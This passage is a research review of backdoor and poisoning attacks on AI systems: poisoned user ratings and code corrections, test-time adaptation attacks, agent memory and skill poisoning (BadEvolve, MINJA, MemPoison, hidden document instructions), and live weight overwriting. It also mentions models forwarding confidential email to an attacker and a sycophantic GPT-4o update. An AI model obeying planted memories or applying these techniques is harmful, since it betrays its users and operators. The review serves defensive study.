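Hillel and colleagues tuned Zephyr on 2,000 rated examples. One in ten came from a simulated attacker, and the rest from a public ratings dataset, which stood in for honest users. The attacker tried to plant one of three payloads: facts about an invented animal, false financial news, or code that connects to a web service without checking its security certificate.

They then tested the tuned model without the attacker's prompt. In one test, the model chose between a normal answer and the attacker's. In the other, it wrote its own answer, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o judged whether it contained the payload.

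| Payload | Choosing between two answers | Writing its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 5% before; 51% after, or 65% with the ordinary question in the attack prompt | Little or no effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples; 16% with 5,000 |
| False financial news | 34% before; 80.7% after | Little or no effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |

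The model's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so an operator who ran only that kind of test would have seen nothing wrong.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, which Souly and colleagues also found for poisoned documents. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback on other subjects does little to counteract the attacker's feedback, because it changes the model in unrelated directions.

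The second column of results is a better guide to the danger, since people normally ask a chatbot a question without offering it two answers. In that column, the attack on facts and news mostly failed. Even when half of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, the false claims appeared in only 16% of the model's own answers. The 73% result for financial news comes from the multiple-choice test, in which the model picked the false headline about a third of the time without any poisoning.

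In another experiment, Hillel and colleagues put plain questions and false answers directly into the tuning data, which an ordinary user could not do. With 200 such examples out of 2,000, the model gave the false answer to 93% of open-ended questions. KTO can therefore teach a model a false fact. The attack seems to fail because the model does not carry the false answer over from the attacker's contrived prompt to the plain question.

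Insecure code made that step much more easily. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model had already learned the insecure pattern and the feedback only had to make it more likely, whereas the invented animal contradicted what the model had learned. If they are right, a rating attack is most dangerous when it strengthens a harmful tendency the model already has. The 60% rate for insecure code in open-ended answers is the most worrying result in the study. The 53% rate in the multiple-choice test is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

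They also repeated the attack on the invented animal with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs of answers where one is preferred. The results were 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. Their wording leaves it unclear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase over the untuned model, but on either reading the DPO results are far below the 51% and 65% under KTO. They nevertheless call the effects comparable and conclude that the weakness does not depend on the tuning method. The results support only the weaker conclusion that the attack had some effect under DPO.

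Hillel and colleagues did not test the attack on a live product. They built a dataset to resemble an attacker's interaction logs, assigned the ratings by rule, and ran the tuning themselves. Their attacker did not have to get past account limits or filters, and all of the attacker's ratings reached the training data. A training loop like Cursor's, which needs large batches before progress shows, might use few or none of one person's ratings. Hillel and colleagues use "persistent" to mean that the changes remain in the weights when the attack prompt is absent. They did not test whether the changes would last through further training on fresh feedback.

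### Is a topic a trigger?

Under Gu and colleagues' definition, a trigger can be any property that divides inputs into two groups, such as whether they ask about this animal. The tuned model answers as the attacker wants when the animal comes up, and its general test scores stay the same, so it has a backdoor under the broad definition.

However, it lacks the secrecy that makes most backdoors hard to find, because anyone who asks about the topic gets the payload, including the operator's testers. The attacker cannot aim it at one person or keep it dormant until a chosen moment. From the outside, it looks like an ordinary mistake. The general test also cannot show how narrow the change is. A model that has learned to accept one invented animal may have become more likely to accept others, in which case the attacker has made it more gullible without giving it a specific hidden rule.

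An ordinary user writes the prompt, so they could in principle include a rare phrase for the model to associate with the payload. Hillel and colleagues did not test this. The model would have to learn to produce the payload in response to the phrase alone, without the rest of the attacker's prompt, and that kind of transfer worked poorly for invented facts.

### When the user can correct the answer

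Many programming assistants let users edit the code they suggest. If the operator trains on the edited version, a user can write part of the training text, which removes the main obstacle Hillel and colleagues faced. In *FDI* (short for feedback data injection), Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) used this channel to plant true triggers.

In this attack, a user submits an unfinished piece of code that contains the trigger, then "corrects" the assistant's suggestion to include the payload. The operator stores the two together as an example of what users want. After training on enough of these examples, the model suggests the payload to anyone whose code contains the trigger.

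Sun and colleagues attacked a local system instead of a commercial service for ethical reasons. They built it from FauxPilot, an open-source code assistant, and CodeGen, a model with 350 million weights. They used public Python code in place of users' corrections, split it into five parts, and trained the model on one after another, using a method designed to stop it from forgetting earlier material.

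One of the three backdoors suggested an outdated and insecure encryption protocol, another advertised a rival software library, and the third installed a package whose name closely resembled a legitimate package's name. The triggers were lines that programmers often write, so victims would set off the backdoors without the attacker's help.

With nine of the 85,082 examples poisoned, or about 0.01%, the attack success rates were 68.6%, 20.5% and 28.7%. With 0.1% poisoned, all three were at least 94%. The model trained on each part of the data five times, including the poisoned examples, but nine is still far fewer than the hundreds of ratings in *LLM Hypnosis*. Much of the difference is probably because the attacker could write the payload and because the training examples closely matched the situation in which the backdoor later had to work.

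Backdoors planted at such low rates did not last. When Sun and colleagues poisoned only the first of the five parts at the 0.01% rate, two backdoors disappeared after one round of clean training and the third after two. At a rate of 1%, the backdoors still worked 31.0% to 95.8% of the time after four clean rounds. Poisoning the last part brought all the backdoors back.

An attacker can also use the live system to learn what it accepts. Sun and colleagues first submitted harmless pairs of phrases that differed in length and form, waited for the update, and checked which pairs the model had learned. They found, for instance, that their own system rejected code with syntax errors but allowed corrections of up to 100 characters.

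They estimate that about ten accounts would be enough to attack a service with 100,000 users who share their data, if each account sends as much feedback as an ordinary user. This assumes that the operator keeps everyone's corrections and trains on them directly. The estimate is also for the low dose, whose effect faded within two rounds, so the attacker would have to keep the accounts active.

Some assistants use corrections without changing the model's weights. They store corrected answers and show the model similar ones as examples when a new question arrives. Sun and colleagues rebuilt one such system, Jigsaw, with GPT-3.5 as its model. It stored 88 of 94 malicious corrections, but the payload appeared in answers to only 0.6% to 8.8% of test questions, depending on the payload and the search method. A malicious example had to resemble the new question closely enough for the system to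 retrieve it, and then had to influence the model's answer.

### Attackers who can alter labels or tasks

Other researchers have planted secret triggers through preference data, but they gave the attacker more access than a user has. Many operators use ratings to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then tune the main model to score well on those predictions. According to *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Rando and Tramèr tampered with the human feedback used to train a reward model so that a particular word set off harmful behaviour in the finished language model. Guo and colleagues added about 200 poisoned tasks to a training set to plant a trigger that weakens a model's refusals. In that training, automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, supplied the rewards. Users would have this kind of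 access if an operator let them contribute tasks or comparisons directly, but an ordinary chat window does not provide it.

A still narrower form of access is the ability to reverse existing preferences, so that the rejected answer in a pair becomes the preferred one. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse this for DPO. They use a simplified model that scores each answer by multiplying its features by a set of weights. In that model, reversing one preference changes the gradient of the loss by a fixed amount, whatever the current weights are:

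change in gradient = ± β × (features of one answer − features of the other)

The attacker's task then becomes a kind of packing problem. Let g be the gradient that the honest data would produce at the weights the attacker wants. Training will settle at those weights only if the reversed preferences cancel g. Yang and colleagues assume that each answer's features form a vector no longer than 1, so one reversal can contribute at most 2β. This gives a minimum:

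number of reversals ≥ (length of g) / (2β)

If g has length 30 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 150 reversals. The actual number may be higher because the available comparisons may not point in useful directions. Some targets are impossible to reach with any set of reversals.

The formula also bears on whether the count or the fraction of poisoned examples matters. The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so when honest comparisons oppose the attacker's target, g tends to grow with the dataset and so does the minimum. A backdoor with a rare trigger avoids this opposition, but if the trigger never appears in the data, an attacker who can only reverse ratings could not plant it in this simplified model. Every existing pair has a value of zero for the trigger's features, so reversing a pair cannot change the weights attached to them. An attacker who also writes prompts could at least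 introduce the trigger phrase.

### Models that adapt to every input

Some systems learn from inputs without any ratings. In test-time adaptation, a model changes its own weights or internal settings in response to the inputs it receives in use, to cope with conditions its training data did not cover. For example, a traffic-sign classifier trained on clear photographs might adapt to snow. The inputs have no labels, so the system needs some other signal to learn from.

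One common method adjusts normalisation. At several points inside the network, the system subtracts the mean of a set of internal values and divides by their standard deviation. An adaptive system recalculates both from the current batch, which may mix inputs from different users. Suppose 19 inputs from honest users produce values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A value of 1 then stays at 1 after normalisation. If an attacker adds a twentieth input with a value of 40, the mean rises to 2 and the standard deviation to about 8.8. An honest user's value of 1 then becomes about −0.11 after normalisation, even though that user's input hasn't changed.

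Another method, used by a system called TENT, adjusts weights to make the model's predictions more confident. It minimises their entropy:

entropy = −(sum over all labels of p × log p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to a label. Entropy is high when the probability is spread across several labels and low when most of it is on one. Because the method has no correct answers to check against, it can make the model more confident in a wrong label as easily as in a right one.

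*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) found that an attacker who supplied 5% of a batch could make the model give a chosen wrong label to a chosen honest input in over 92% of cases. The test used ImageNet-C, a standard set of photographs with added distortions such as noise and blur. The attacker knew the model's current weights and could read the other inputs in the batch, access that a malicious insider might have but a normal customer would not. In most experiments, the researchers designed the malicious inputs to exploit the normalisation step and ignored the small weight update, so much of the effect should end when the system recalculates its averages for the next batch.

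In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) assumed that the attacker could submit inputs but not see the model's weights or answers. The attacker prepared the inputs on a substitute model trained on similar data. Ten of these poisoned inputs reduced one adaptive model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. The same type of model lost only 6.13 percentage points of accuracy when poisoned inputs made up a tenth of the stream.

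The attack by Wu and colleagues makes the model misclassify one input or raises its error rate on a whole batch, and the one by Cong and colleagues lowers accuracy in general, but neither plants a trigger.

A later study, *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024), suggests that both attacks make adaptation look more fragile than it is. It tested the attacks under stricter conditions. The attacker knew only the model's original weights, could not see other users' inputs, and had to send poisoned inputs during normal use instead of delivering them all before adaptation began. Su and colleagues also designed stronger attacks for these conditions. The table shows the share of honest inputs that four adaptation methods got wrong on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small distorted photographs.

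| Adaptation method | No attack | Attack adapted from Wu and colleagues | Attack adapted from Cong and colleagues | New attack by Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72% | 26.04% | 33.78% | 73.86% |
| EATA | 18.03% | 18.94% | 23.37% | 29.73% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 17.72% | 16.57% | 17.54% |
| ROID | 16.37% | 17.77% | 18.76% | 17.00% |

Without adaptation, the model got 43.81% wrong. The new attack, which uses inputs that make the model's predictions uncertain among wrong labels, made TENT much less accurate than the unadapted model. The same attack hardly affected CoTTA or ROID. Both average their weights over many updates, as Wang and Chaudhuri suggested, which reduces the influence of one bad batch. Su and colleagues also recommend ignoring inputs that produce uncertain predictions, training on altered copies of each input, and occasionally restoring some of the original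 weights.

CoTTA was not robust on every dataset, and an older type of attack raised its error rate on ImageNet-C from 62.51% to 72.39%. The safety of test-time adaptation therefore depends heavily on the method and the data. All of these attacks, including the new ones, only lower accuracy.

### Triggers without labels

Planting a trigger in an adaptive model is harder than lowering its accuracy, because inputs in a batch affect one another. If the attacker makes the model classify one stop sign as a speed limit, it tends to misclassify similar stop signs in the batch the same way. The operator may then notice a suspicious number of speed limit predictions, even without knowing the correct labels.

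*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attacker who knows the model's original weights and practises the attack on a private copy. In each practice run, the attacker sorts some images into three groups: the first carries the trigger and represents the victims, the second receives small changes that the attacker can adjust, and the third stays untouched to represent everybody else. The attacker searches for changes to the second group that push the model's predictions for the first towards the chosen label while leaving its predictions for the third as they were.

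These two goals conflicted in 99.9% of the search steps, where a change that helped the attack tended to make it easier to notice. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore prioritize the attack over concealment. They report that about 90% of triggered inputs received the attacker's label, while the overall pattern of predictions stayed close to normal.

This is a real trigger, and the attacker needs no control over labels or training data. But the attacker must get inputs into the same batch as the victim's, and the trigger must reach the victim's input by some other route, such as a sticker on an object that the victim's camera records. Nguyen and Nguyen call the result backdoor-like behaviour, which seems right, because a rule that works only while the attacker's inputs are in the batch is weaker than one that stays in the model after the attacker leaves.

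An attacker can also plant a trigger through unlabelled data that an operator collects before adapting the model to it. *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (2024) reports average attack success rates of 81.6% and 57.6% for two adaptation methods on a set of office images. The attacker poisons a dataset, so their inputs don't need to be in the same batch as the victim's. This setting is closer to periodic retraining on stored user inputs than to adapting to each batch as it arrives.

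### What real users have done

The best-known campaign against a deployed chatbot targeted Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and advertised as getting smarter through conversation. Within about a day, users had got it to post racist and other abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research wrote shortly afterwards that a coordinated attack by some users had exploited a vulnerability, but he did not say what it was. The campaign did not involve a trigger, and some of the abusive posts were text that users had told Tay to repeat, which requires no learning. Tay is therefore poor evidence even for online poisoning, although people often cite it as an example.

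Spammers' attacks on Gmail are a clearer case of poisoning through feedback. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, described groups that reported large amounts of spam as legitimate mail to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers used the same kind of button as honest users. But they wanted more of their mail to get through in general, and Bursztein did not describe a hidden trigger.

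Feedback can also change a commercial model even when nobody is attacking it. As an example of the risks of learning from feedback, Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. The sycophancy appeared across many conversations, and users noticed it quickly.

Neither Hillel and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report a confirmed case in which ordinary users planted a trigger in a commercial product. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because a successful backdoor would give most users no reason to complain. Tay's abuse, by contrast, was public, and Google could see a large number of false reports.

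## Can an agent be led to write a backdoor into its own memory or skills?

An attacker who can only rate a chatbot's answers has to rely on training to carry a planted rule from one situation to another. Many agents are easier to attack because, although their weights stay fixed, they save text as they work and reread it later. An attacker only has to get a rule into that text. Researchers have done this by submitting tasks, by asking ordinary questions, and by hiding instructions in documents that an agent reads on behalf of another user. Their success rates vary widely, partly because a planted rule has no effect until the agent retrieves it and acts on it.

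### Learning without changing the weights

A language model's answer depends on its weights and on the text it is given. An agent with a memory adds stored text to each new input. Let w be the weights, M everything the agent has stored, and R(x, M) the part of M that it retrieves for an input x. Then:

answer = f(x, R(x, M); w)

An agent can therefore change its behaviour by changing M alone. This counts as learning because events in one session alter what the agent does in later ones. M may hold facts about a user, records of past tasks, or skills.

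Suppose an agent gets several spreadsheet tasks wrong because the dates were saved as text. It might write a skill with an instruction to convert dates before sorting, then load that skill for similar tasks. But a skill can also contain a rule such as "if the workbook has an archive sheet, leave out the last row". This rule is a backdoor in which the archive sheet is the trigger and leaving out the row is the payload. The agent handles every other workbook normally.

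A backdoor in a model's weights has to build up through many small updates, and Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to plant one. In an agent's memory, a single stored sentence can state the whole rule. People can read that sentence, unlike a weight, but they would have to look for it among everything else the agent has saved.

### Tasks that teach a bad skill

*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on self-evolving agents, which write and revise their own skills. These agents use a language model in two roles. The solver attempts a batch of tasks. The evolver then reads the records of those attempts, including whether the answers were right, and edits the skills that the solver will use next. The attacker can only add tasks to the set the agent learns from, and cannot edit the skills, the records or the models.

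Each poisoned task is an ordinary task with a trigger and an instruction for what to do when the trigger is present. The solver tends to follow the instruction because it is part of the task. The evolver finds the same pattern in many records and may write it into a skill as a general procedure. When a later task contains the trigger but not the instruction, the agent produces the payload because its own skill calls for it.

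The attack, called BadEvolve, has to get through four stages. The evolver must write the rule into a skill, the solver must load that skill, the solver must follow the rule, and following it must have the intended effect. The chance of success is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the stages before it:

success = P(written) × P(loaded) × P(followed) × P(effect)

Lin and colleagues saw failures at each of the first three stages. In one case, the evolver reasoned only about wrong answers and never recorded the rule. In another, it recorded the rule in a skill that the solver didn't open. In a third, the solver opened the skill but left out the payload.

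Improving one stage can also break another. In one experiment, a rewritten instruction raised the rate at which the evolver recorded the rule from 40% to 80%, but the solver stopped loading the skill, so the attack never worked. An attacker who saw only the final result would not know which stage to fix. BadEvolve therefore measures every stage on the attacker's own copy of the agent. A second language model rewrites the instruction to address the stage that failed, and the attacker keeps the new version only if it does better. Rejected versions go into a log so that the model does not repeat them.

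In one example, the solver loaded and followed the attacker's rule whenever it was in a skill, but the evolver wrote it into a skill in only 40% of runs because it treated the rule as irrelevant to getting answers right. When the attacker presented the rule as a step in reading the table, the evolver recorded it in 80% of runs, and the attack's overall success rate rose from 40.0% to 79.5%.

### How well BadEvolve worked

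Lin and colleagues tested four systems for evolving skills (Trace2Skill, SkillGrad, SkillOpt and A-Evolve) on three benchmarks: one of real spreadsheet tasks, one of questions about Wikipedia tables, and one of questions about US Treasury bulletins. They added 20 poisoned tasks in each case and used Kimi-K2.5, a language model from Moonshot AI, both to solve the tasks and to evolve the skills.

Across the twelve combinations, the attack success rate averaged 79.6% and ranged from 59.3% to 100%. A simpler attack that used a fixed recipe for the poisoned tasks averaged 37.6%, and another that revised the tasks using mainly the final success rate averaged 27.8%. Accuracy on clean tasks averaged 1.1 percentage points lower than after clean learning, although in one combination it fell from 77.2% to 71.3%.

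Many of the twelve rates are close to 67% or 100%. Each is an average over three runs, so the rule may have taken hold almost completely in some runs and not at all in others.

The payload in these tests only required the agent to copy a reference number from the input into its output, which looks like routine record-keeping. The results show that an attacker can install a conditional rule, but one with an obviously harmful payload might be harder to get past the evolver.

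A second set of tests used a more damaging payload, in which the agent changed correct answers to wrong ones when the trigger was present. In one case the agent correctly added 11 and 13 to get 24, then followed its skill and answered 25. On the Wikipedia questions with A-Evolve, the trigger caused wrong answers on 80.0% of the questions that Kimi-K2.5 otherwise got right, and on 54.1% of those that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 otherwise got right. Accuracy without the trigger was almost unchanged. With Trace2Skill, the rate for Kimi-K2.5 was 34.0%.

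The attacker in these experiments knows which system the agent uses to evolve its skills, and has the clean tasks it will learn from, plus a separate set for testing. The attacker also supplies the official answer to each poisoned task, so in the wrong-answer tests the agent receives feedback that the wrong answer is right. These advantages are plausible for an open-source system that learns from public tasks, but much less so for a company's private one.

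The attacker does not need to know which language model the victim uses. When Lin and colleagues prepared the poisoned tasks on other models and then attacked Kimi-K2.5, the average success rate was 84.6% across two of the systems and two benchmarks.

The 20 poisoned tasks were also a large share of the total, 29% to 33%, because the agents learned from only 40 or 50 clean ones. Success generally rose as the number of poisoned tasks went from 1 to 40, but the clean set stayed the same size, so the poisoned share rose too. An evolver extracts recurring patterns, so 20 poisoned tasks among thousands might not produce a rule.

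### Planting memories by asking questions

Some agents store past questions together with the reasoning that answered them, and use the most similar ones as examples when a new question arrives. Similarity usually comes from embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. For a question with embedding a and a stored record with embedding b, a common measure is:

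similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4), a record at (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and a record at (5, 0) has a similarity of 15/25, or 0.6. An agent that retrieves only one record takes the one at (4, 3). An attacker therefore wants to store records that resemble the victim's future questions.

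*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how an ordinary user can lead an agent to write a backdoor into its own memory when all users share that memory. In the medical version of the attack, called MINJA, the attacker asks about the victim's patient number and adds a false note that this patient's data is now stored under a different number. The agent looks up the wrong patient and stores the question along with its own faulty reasoning.

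The attacker then asks similar questions with shorter and shorter versions of the note. The agent keeps making the same substitution because it retrieves its own earlier records as examples. Eventually it stores an ordinary-looking question paired with reasoning that leads to the wrong patient. When a doctor later asks about the victim, the agent is likely to retrieve that record and copy its reasoning. The trigger is the patient number, which the doctor supplies without the attacker's involvement.

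Dong and colleagues tested agents for medical records, online shopping and general knowledge. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim led to the attacker's chosen reasoning. But the agents' memories were nearly empty at the start, with four records for the medical agent and none for the others. The simulated honest users asked 30 or 50 questions, none about the victim, and the attacker asked 10 or 15 about the victim.

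The results partly depended on this lack of competition. On one hospital dataset, the attack success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% when the number of honest questions rose from 25 to 100. The rate stayed above 80% on a second hospital dataset and on the shopping site. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in the first dataset are short and similar in form, so records about other patients often displace the malicious ones.

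### The re-test with earlier memories

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the medical attack on an agent that already had six legitimate memories, two of them about the victim (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, January 2026). The table shows how often the attack worked.

| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
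|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six honest memories | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six honest memories | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six honest memories | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

With only three records to go on, the agent mostly saw honest examples. Retrieving more of them let the malicious ones back in.

This is good evidence that MINJA depends on what else is in memory, but it does not show that the attack fails in practice. Sunil and colleagues tested one pair of patients and two small models. Their attacker asked two poisoned questions in the first two rows of the table and four in the others, far fewer than in the original experiments. Their agent also measured similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one question into another, which is cruder than comparing embeddings.

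Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to poison. That is probably true for patients who are discussed often, but a patient who has never been discussed may have few genuine records to compete with the attacker's, however large the memory is. The same lack of competition helps a rare trigger in training data.

### Memories that the agent filters and rewrites

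Many newer memory systems save selected facts rather than whole conversations. A language model picks out facts that seem worth keeping, rewrites them and may split them into separate entries. This can break a backdoor by accident. The system may discard an odd trigger phrase as noise, store the trigger and the payload separately, or reword the trigger so it no longer matches the attacker's later input.

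In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to survive all three. The attacker joins the trigger and the payload in a single statement that makes sense only if both parts stay together. The trigger also resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because models usually copy names exactly when they rewrite text.

The attacker then searches for a name-like trigger that makes retrieval reliable. The search tries to reduce two quantities, computed with an embedding model on the attacker's own computer:

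concentration = average squared distance of triggered texts from their common centre

overlap = average of max(0, δ − distance from a triggered text to the centre of a group of ordinary texts)

A low concentration score means that texts with the trigger have similar embeddings, so a new question containing the trigger is likely to retrieve the poisoned memory. The overlap score is zero when every triggered text is at least a distance δ from the centres of the ordinary groups, so ordinary questions are unlikely to retrieve that memory. The two scores correspond to the two conditions in the definition of a backdoor.

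Wang and colleagues tested personal, medical and financial agents with three memory systems that filter their input. Each agent began with 2,000 ordinary memories, and the attacker normally added one poisoned memory in one message. The attack's success rate was 77% to 95%. MINJA's rate was 1% to 26% against the same filters, although it was built to target questions about a chosen subject, not to make one trigger work in any question. When the attacker used the optimised trigger without the joining statement, the success rate fell to zero in two of the memory systems and to 10% to 18% in the third.

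With up to 7,000 ordinary memories, a triggered question still retrieved the poisoned one more than 95% of the time, which makes it less likely that a large memory protects an agent through dilution. Ordinary memories can be retrieved instead of MINJA's records because they concern similar questions, but almost nothing in them resembles MemPoison's trigger. However, MemPoison requires the trigger to appear in the victim's conversation. The attacker can hide it in a document that the victim asks the agent to read, or choose a phrase that the victim is likely to use.

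### Poison in a document

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls sleeper memory poisoning, in which an attacker with no account with the victim's assistant hides an instruction in a web page, email or shared file. When the victim asks the assistant to read it, the assistant may save a false memory about the victim, such as a preference for a certain brand or a habit of uploading finished files to a certain website. The memory can then affect a conversation weeks later, after the document has gone.

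Their main attack uses one reusable template for many documents and many false memories. They measured separately how often the assistant saved the memory, how often a later session retrieved it, and how often the assistant then behaved as the attacker wanted. For the last two measurements, they put the false memories into storage themselves, because a model that rarely saved them would have left too few to study.

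The table gives the results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as how it handles files. The last two columns cover later tasks related to the false memory.

| Model | Saved the false memory | Memory retrieved later | Agent acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
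| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused to save these memories but acted on most of them once they were stored, so its resistance came almost entirely from refusing to save them. It saved far more (64.2%) of the memories intended to change its opinions or manner in conversation, and GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of those.

The saving rates also depend on the software around the model. When a separate program decided what to save, GPT-5.5's rate for the action memories fell from 91.5% to 46.5%. The rate also fell when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it the kind of set-up that Claude or Gemini normally has, which uses different rules for presenting documents and saving memories.

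False memories had much less effect on unrelated tasks. The agents retrieved them only 13% to 18% of the time, and acted on 6% to 17% of those they retrieved. A false memory's topic therefore works as a loose trigger. One about drinks can go unused until the victim asks for help with shopping, but the attacker cannot control exactly when that happens.

Depending on the model, the whole attack, from reading the document to the later behaviour, worked in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests on related conversations and 3.0% to 66.0% of tests on related agent actions. The higher success rates for single steps, such as 99.8%, are a poor measure of the danger unless the other steps succeed too.

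### Storing a rule and acting on it

An agent that stores a malicious rule without acting on it may look safe. Leong (2026) tested this in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* with 29 commercial models and model versions from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first session, a user asked the agent to find company rules and save them. One document it found was a fake compliance notice requiring that outgoing email be copied to the attacker's address. After two unrelated sessions, a user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update.

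Seven of the 29 models sent the confidential update to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs. Newer versions did not steadily improve. GPT-5 sent the update in one of ten runs, and GPT-5.1 sent it in all ten. Most of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models did not usually store the forwarding rule in the first place.

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the rule but sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs each. This test gave the rule little chance to take effect, because the user had asked only for a draft and these models hardly sent any email. When Leong supplied the text and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 copied the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6.

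An operator could draw the wrong conclusion in the same way, since an agent can pass a test only because the test never requires the action that the rule changes. However, Leong's follow-up was small and exploratory, and its set-up made storage unusually likely because the user explicitly asked the agent to save rules and two of the three documents in the collection were malicious.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows a poisoned memory through a longer period of ordinary work. It tests five memory systems on a benchmark of 155 task sequences in office administration, travel, banking and workplace messaging. The attacker acts only once, adding text to a result that the agent receives from a tool, such as the contents of an email.

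Yang and colleagues measure success by the share of sequences in which the agent does what the attacker wants at least once after the session with the poisoned text, and by the share of all later tasks in which it does so. Suppose there are ten sequences with 20 later tasks each, and the agent carries out the payload exactly once in each of five sequences and never in the others. The first measure is 5/10, or 50%, and the second is 5/200, or 2.5%. The second is more informative when the planted rule slightly favours a product, but the first is better for a rule that leaks a password, because a single leak is enough for the attacker.

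Poison can also spread within a memory. If the agent retrieves a malicious rule and acts on it, it may save a record of what it did, and that record can influence later sessions even if the original entry is no longer retrieved. Yang and colleagues call this propagation. Deleting the first bad entry may therefore not be enough to clean the memory.

All five memory systems were vulnerable, but to different degrees. Tailoring the poisoned text to a particular system increased attack success by about 2% to 31%. Results from one memory design therefore do not reliably predict results from another, even when both use the same language model.

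### Private and shared memory

If each user has a private memory, a poisoned entry affects only that user's later sessions. An attacker cannot add an entry to that memory by asking questions from another account, so MINJA does not work unless the attacker takes over the victim's account. A poisoned document does not require access to the account, because the victim's own assistant reads the document and saves the entry. One document can affect many users if they ask their assistants to read it, but each assistant has to save the entry separately.

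In a shared memory, one person's entry can influence the answers everyone else gets. The medical agents in the MINJA experiments work this way, since the hospital's staff benefit from one another's past questions. Wang and colleagues give the commercial example of Claude Tag, an Anthropic assistant that works in the messaging service Slack and builds a memory of each channel it serves. They argue that any member of a channel, or anyone who has taken over a member's account, could influence what such an assistant later tells the others. They present this as a plausible setting for their attack but do not report attacking Claude Tag.

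Self-written skills can spread just as widely if an operator combines tasks from many users and gives everyone the resulting skills. An attacker who contributed some of those tasks could then affect people who never read the attacker's documents or shared a conversation with the attacker. Leong also suggests, but did not demonstrate, that if several models share a memory, one may store a rule without acting on it and another may later carry it out.

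### Memory manipulation in products

Pulipaka and colleagues tried some of their attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their automated tests, so these figures are not general success rates. They do show that the weakness exists in real products.

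Pulipaka and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender security research team and an earlier industry report as evidence that malicious web pages and planted recommendations can corrupt an assistant's memory in realistic settings. A planted recommendation might be a saved note to favour one company's products. A customer's question about that kind of product is enough to trigger it, without any secret phrase, and the customer may take the answer for ordinary advice.

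## Can the weights be changed directly while the model is running?

A program that can write to the part of the computer's memory holding a model's weights can alter the model directly while it is running, just as anyone who can edit an agent's stored notes can change what the agent does. This is possible because the processor reads the weights from memory whenever it handles an input.

Researchers have planted backdoors by changing a running model's weights, either with software that overwrites them or by exploiting a physical weakness in memory chips. The attacker doesn't have to wait for the operator's next update or hope that the model will learn the planted rule during training. But they have to run a program on the same machine as the model, and usually have to know the model's weights beforehand. Researchers also disagree about how well the attacks on memory chips work outside simulations.

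### Overwriting weights in a live process

An operating system normally stops one program from writing to another's memory, but it lets administrators do so. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker has broken into the machine and gained administrator rights. The attacker also needs a copy of the model, perhaps extracted from another unit of the same product, to work out new values for some of the weights. A small program then finds those weights in the victim's memory and overwrites them.

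The attacker takes some ordinary examples and adds copies that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label, much as Gu and colleagues did. To choose which weights to change, the attacker calculates the average gradient of the loss for every weight on this mixed data and picks the weights with the largest gradients in each layer. The attacker retrains only those weights, because many models are tens or hundreds of megabytes, and sending that much data to the victim's machine could set off an alarm.

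Costales and colleagues tested patches on four models. The table shows the results of changing up to 100 neighbouring weights in every layer.

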